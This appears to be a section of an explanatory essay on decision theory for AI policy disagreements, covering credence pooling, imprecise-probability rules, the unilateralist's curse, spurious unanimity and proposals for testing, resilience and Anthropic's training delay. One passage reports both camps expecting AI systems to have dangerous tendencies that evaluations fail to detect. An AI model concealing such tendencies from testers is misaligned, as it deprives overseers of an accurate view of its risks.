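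The choice between the two pooling rules therefore matters only for precautions that cost between 1.7% and 10% of the loss. All three credences support a precaution that costs 0.1%, and none supports one that costs 15%. A less effective precaution has to cost less to be worth taking. If it removes only half the danger, p must be more than twice c, so a credence of 1.7% no longer justifies a cost of 1%.

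Pooling credences can also give a different answer from voting on what to do. If three advisers held these three credences and the precaution cost 2% of the loss, two of them would vote against it. But their average credence of 3.9% supports it, because the average reflects how large the third adviser thinks the risk is, while a vote doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or rules to work from. Nor can anyone reliably estimate the benefits a restriction would forgo, or be sure that it would reduce the risk. They add that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that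 reasonable people can reject.

These are good reasons to distrust an exact answer, but you still need to compare costs with risks. If you decline a precaution that you think would work and would cost 1% of the loss, you are acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%.

### Doing without a single probability

You could instead represent your opinion as a range, such as 0.12% to 10%, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. If different credences in the range favour different options, you then need a rule for choosing an option. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares several such rules.

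To see how they differ, suppose a half measure is also available that costs 2.6% of the full loss and halves the danger. The table shows each option's expected loss at either end of the range, including the cost of any precaution, as a percentage of the full loss. An option's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best option at the same credence.

| Option | Credence of 0.12% | Credence of 10% | Largest regret |
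|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 10 | 5 |
| Half measure, costing 2.6% | 2.66 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Full precaution, costing 5% | 5 | 5 | 4.88 |

A rule called maximality permits any option unless another is better on every credence in the range, so here it permits all three. E-admissibility is stricter and permits only options that are best on at least one credence. It rules out the half measure, because doing nothing is better than it below 5.2% and the full precaution is better than it above 4.8%.

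The main complaint about both rules is that they permit too much. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) turns this into an argument against imprecise credences. In its example, your credence in some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. You can take a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and straight afterwards a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both would win you $5 whatever happens. But each bet has a negative expected payoff on some credence in your range, so a permissive rule lets you refuse them both.

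You could avoid this by judging the two bets together as a single plan, since refusing both is worse than accepting both, whichever credence you use. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* disputes the principle about sequences of choices that Elga relies on. Still, a government that makes one decision about AI at a time can't always know which later choices will complete the plan.

Maximin is more decisive. You choose the option whose worst expected loss across the experts' models is lowest. This favours the full precaution, which never loses more than 5%. In this example the rule amounts to adopting the highest credence in the range, so it would support paying up to 10% of the loss even if 99 of 100 experts said 0.12%.

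Maximin also depends heavily on which experts you include. If you add one who gives catastrophe a 50% chance, you should accept a loss up to half as large as the catastrophe to prevent it. Suppose you instead add one who thinks the full precaution itself has a 15% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, perhaps because they fear that slowing AI down would let a dictatorship build it first. The full precaution's worst expected loss then rises to 20%, so under maximin you should take the half measure, whose expected loss is at most 7.6%.

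Robust choice means looking for an option that does tolerably well under many assumptions. Planners use it under deep uncertainty, when they can't agree on the probabilities or on how the options would work. One version minimises the largest regret, which here favours the half measure. This seems sensible if the minister wants to avoid a serious mistake whichever group is right, although E-admissibility rules the half measure out. But the result again depends on the range of credences. If the highest credence were 50%, the largest regret from the half measure would be 22.6, and the full precaution would be the robust choice.

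### When one actor is enough

These rules assume that somebody makes a single decision for everyone, but often several people can each act alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a few European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

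Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone wants only the common good. Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If each acts on their own judgement, the chance that somebody does it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

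If any one person can act alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one person, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more mistaken in a larger group.

The same calculation applies when any member of a group can block a good measure, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good resolution harmful, at least one will veto it 23% of the time.

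Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They could share their information, hold a majority vote, or require stronger evidence when more people are in the same position. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of error, a majority vote will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Voting helps much less if they are likely to make the same mistake, but in that case having more people who could act alone also adds less risk.

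One advantage of a vote is that the losers can keep their opinions. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", which resembles the distinction in science between believing a theory and pursuing it. But conciliationists would say that the losers should often change their beliefs too. If you favor releasing a dangerous technology, and nineteen equally able people could have released it but chose not to, their restraint is evidence that you have misjudged it.

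The most obvious objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record may not support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. It also matters whether others can undo the act, since a government can respond to a leaked report but nobody has managed to remove the introduced rabbits.

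### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Unanimity can mislead a group as well. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to sweep away the traditional way of life. The other group wants to preserve that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge.

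Suppose the first group thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge will transform the country, and values transformation at +10 and no transformation at −10. The expected value of the bridge for this group is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or +6. The second group puts the chance at 20% and has the opposite values, so for this group the bridge is also worth +6. But if you average the two groups' probabilities and values, you get a 50% chance of transformation and a value of zero either way, so the bridge is worth nothing even though both groups want it.

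Something similar could happen with a proposal to let anyone download a powerful AI model. One supporter may expect such models to become immensely powerful and want everyone to have that power. Another may be horrified by that prospect but think it very unlikely. Each would withdraw their support if they accepted the other's forecast.

Mongin also shows that two people can agree about a probability when an observer who knows less than either of them should conclude that they are wrong. Suppose an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers should conclude that it is even. Someone who had drawn a black ball would expect the total to be zero, which is even, so both must have drawn white, making the total two. If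 they heard each other's answers, they would change their minds too.

### Measures that both camps can support

We can avoid spurious unanimity by checking that a measure still looks worthwhile when we keep a person's values fixed and replace their forecast with the other side's. A measure is more likely to pass this check if it has benefits that don't depend on AI. Suppose better pandemic defences would cost 1% of the loss from a catastrophe and prevent it, and would also save 0.9% by stopping ordinary outbreaks. Their net cost is 0.1%, so they are worthwhile even at the sceptics' credence of 0.12%.

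In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), people from both camps list policies they all support. They want AI developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to employ more people who understand the technology. The agreement seems mostly genuine because they also share several of the reasons for it. They all think that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems act on human values, and that rapid, secret progress would be dangerous.

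Evidence about who is right is also worth paying for, but only if it could change what you do. Suppose the risk of a loss is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, and a test would tell you which. Without the test, you should take a precaution that costs 5% of the loss. With it, you would pay the 5% half the time and accept the 0.12% risk the other half, for an average cost of 2.56% of the loss. The test is therefore worth up to 2.44% of the loss. If you had to wait unprotected for the result, a risk of more than about 2.4% during that time would cancel the benefit.

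An answer can change your credence a great deal without affecting a particular decision. Learning the answer to a crux would move Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participant from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%. If a precaution is worth taking at any credence above 5%, the participant would take it either way. The answer would matter if the threshold were 10%.

The two camps in Asterisk are working on measurements that would show early which future is coming. This may be hard, since they had met to look for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Tests of whether AI can do open-ended research are promising. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI automates AI research.

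### Resilience, testing and delay

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthetic DNA orders and using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. They argue that restricting access to powerful models is a brittle defence because freely downloadable models are only months behind. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky also call for resilience, arguing that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can make it safe.

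Critics doubt that such defences would hold against much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and overturn any assumption about what it can't do. This is a reason to take further measures while still building resilience, except through steps such as releasing models openly, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as resilience but admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

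Outside testing has support from both camps and could also supply evidence about the cruxes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes laws that would require it and wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, backs these proposals and a government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over judgements of risk because the science of risk assessment is immature. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they worry that it will grow into a licensing system that lets governments control research. Both camps in Asterisk expect AI systems to have dangerous tendencies that tests often fail to detect.

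Amodei's most concrete step was to delay the start of Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company needed time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

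In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. That is a strong objection if the aim is to give the world more time. It is weaker against Amodei's stated aim, because six weeks of work could make the AI model harder to steal or safer to use even if equally capable systems arrive almost as soon. A sceptic also has little reason to object, since Anthropic bears most of the burden.

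A general pause would have far greater downsides, and one developer could end it by carrying on. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to continue, the pause would have a 65% chance of failing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then go as slowly as possible without falling behind.
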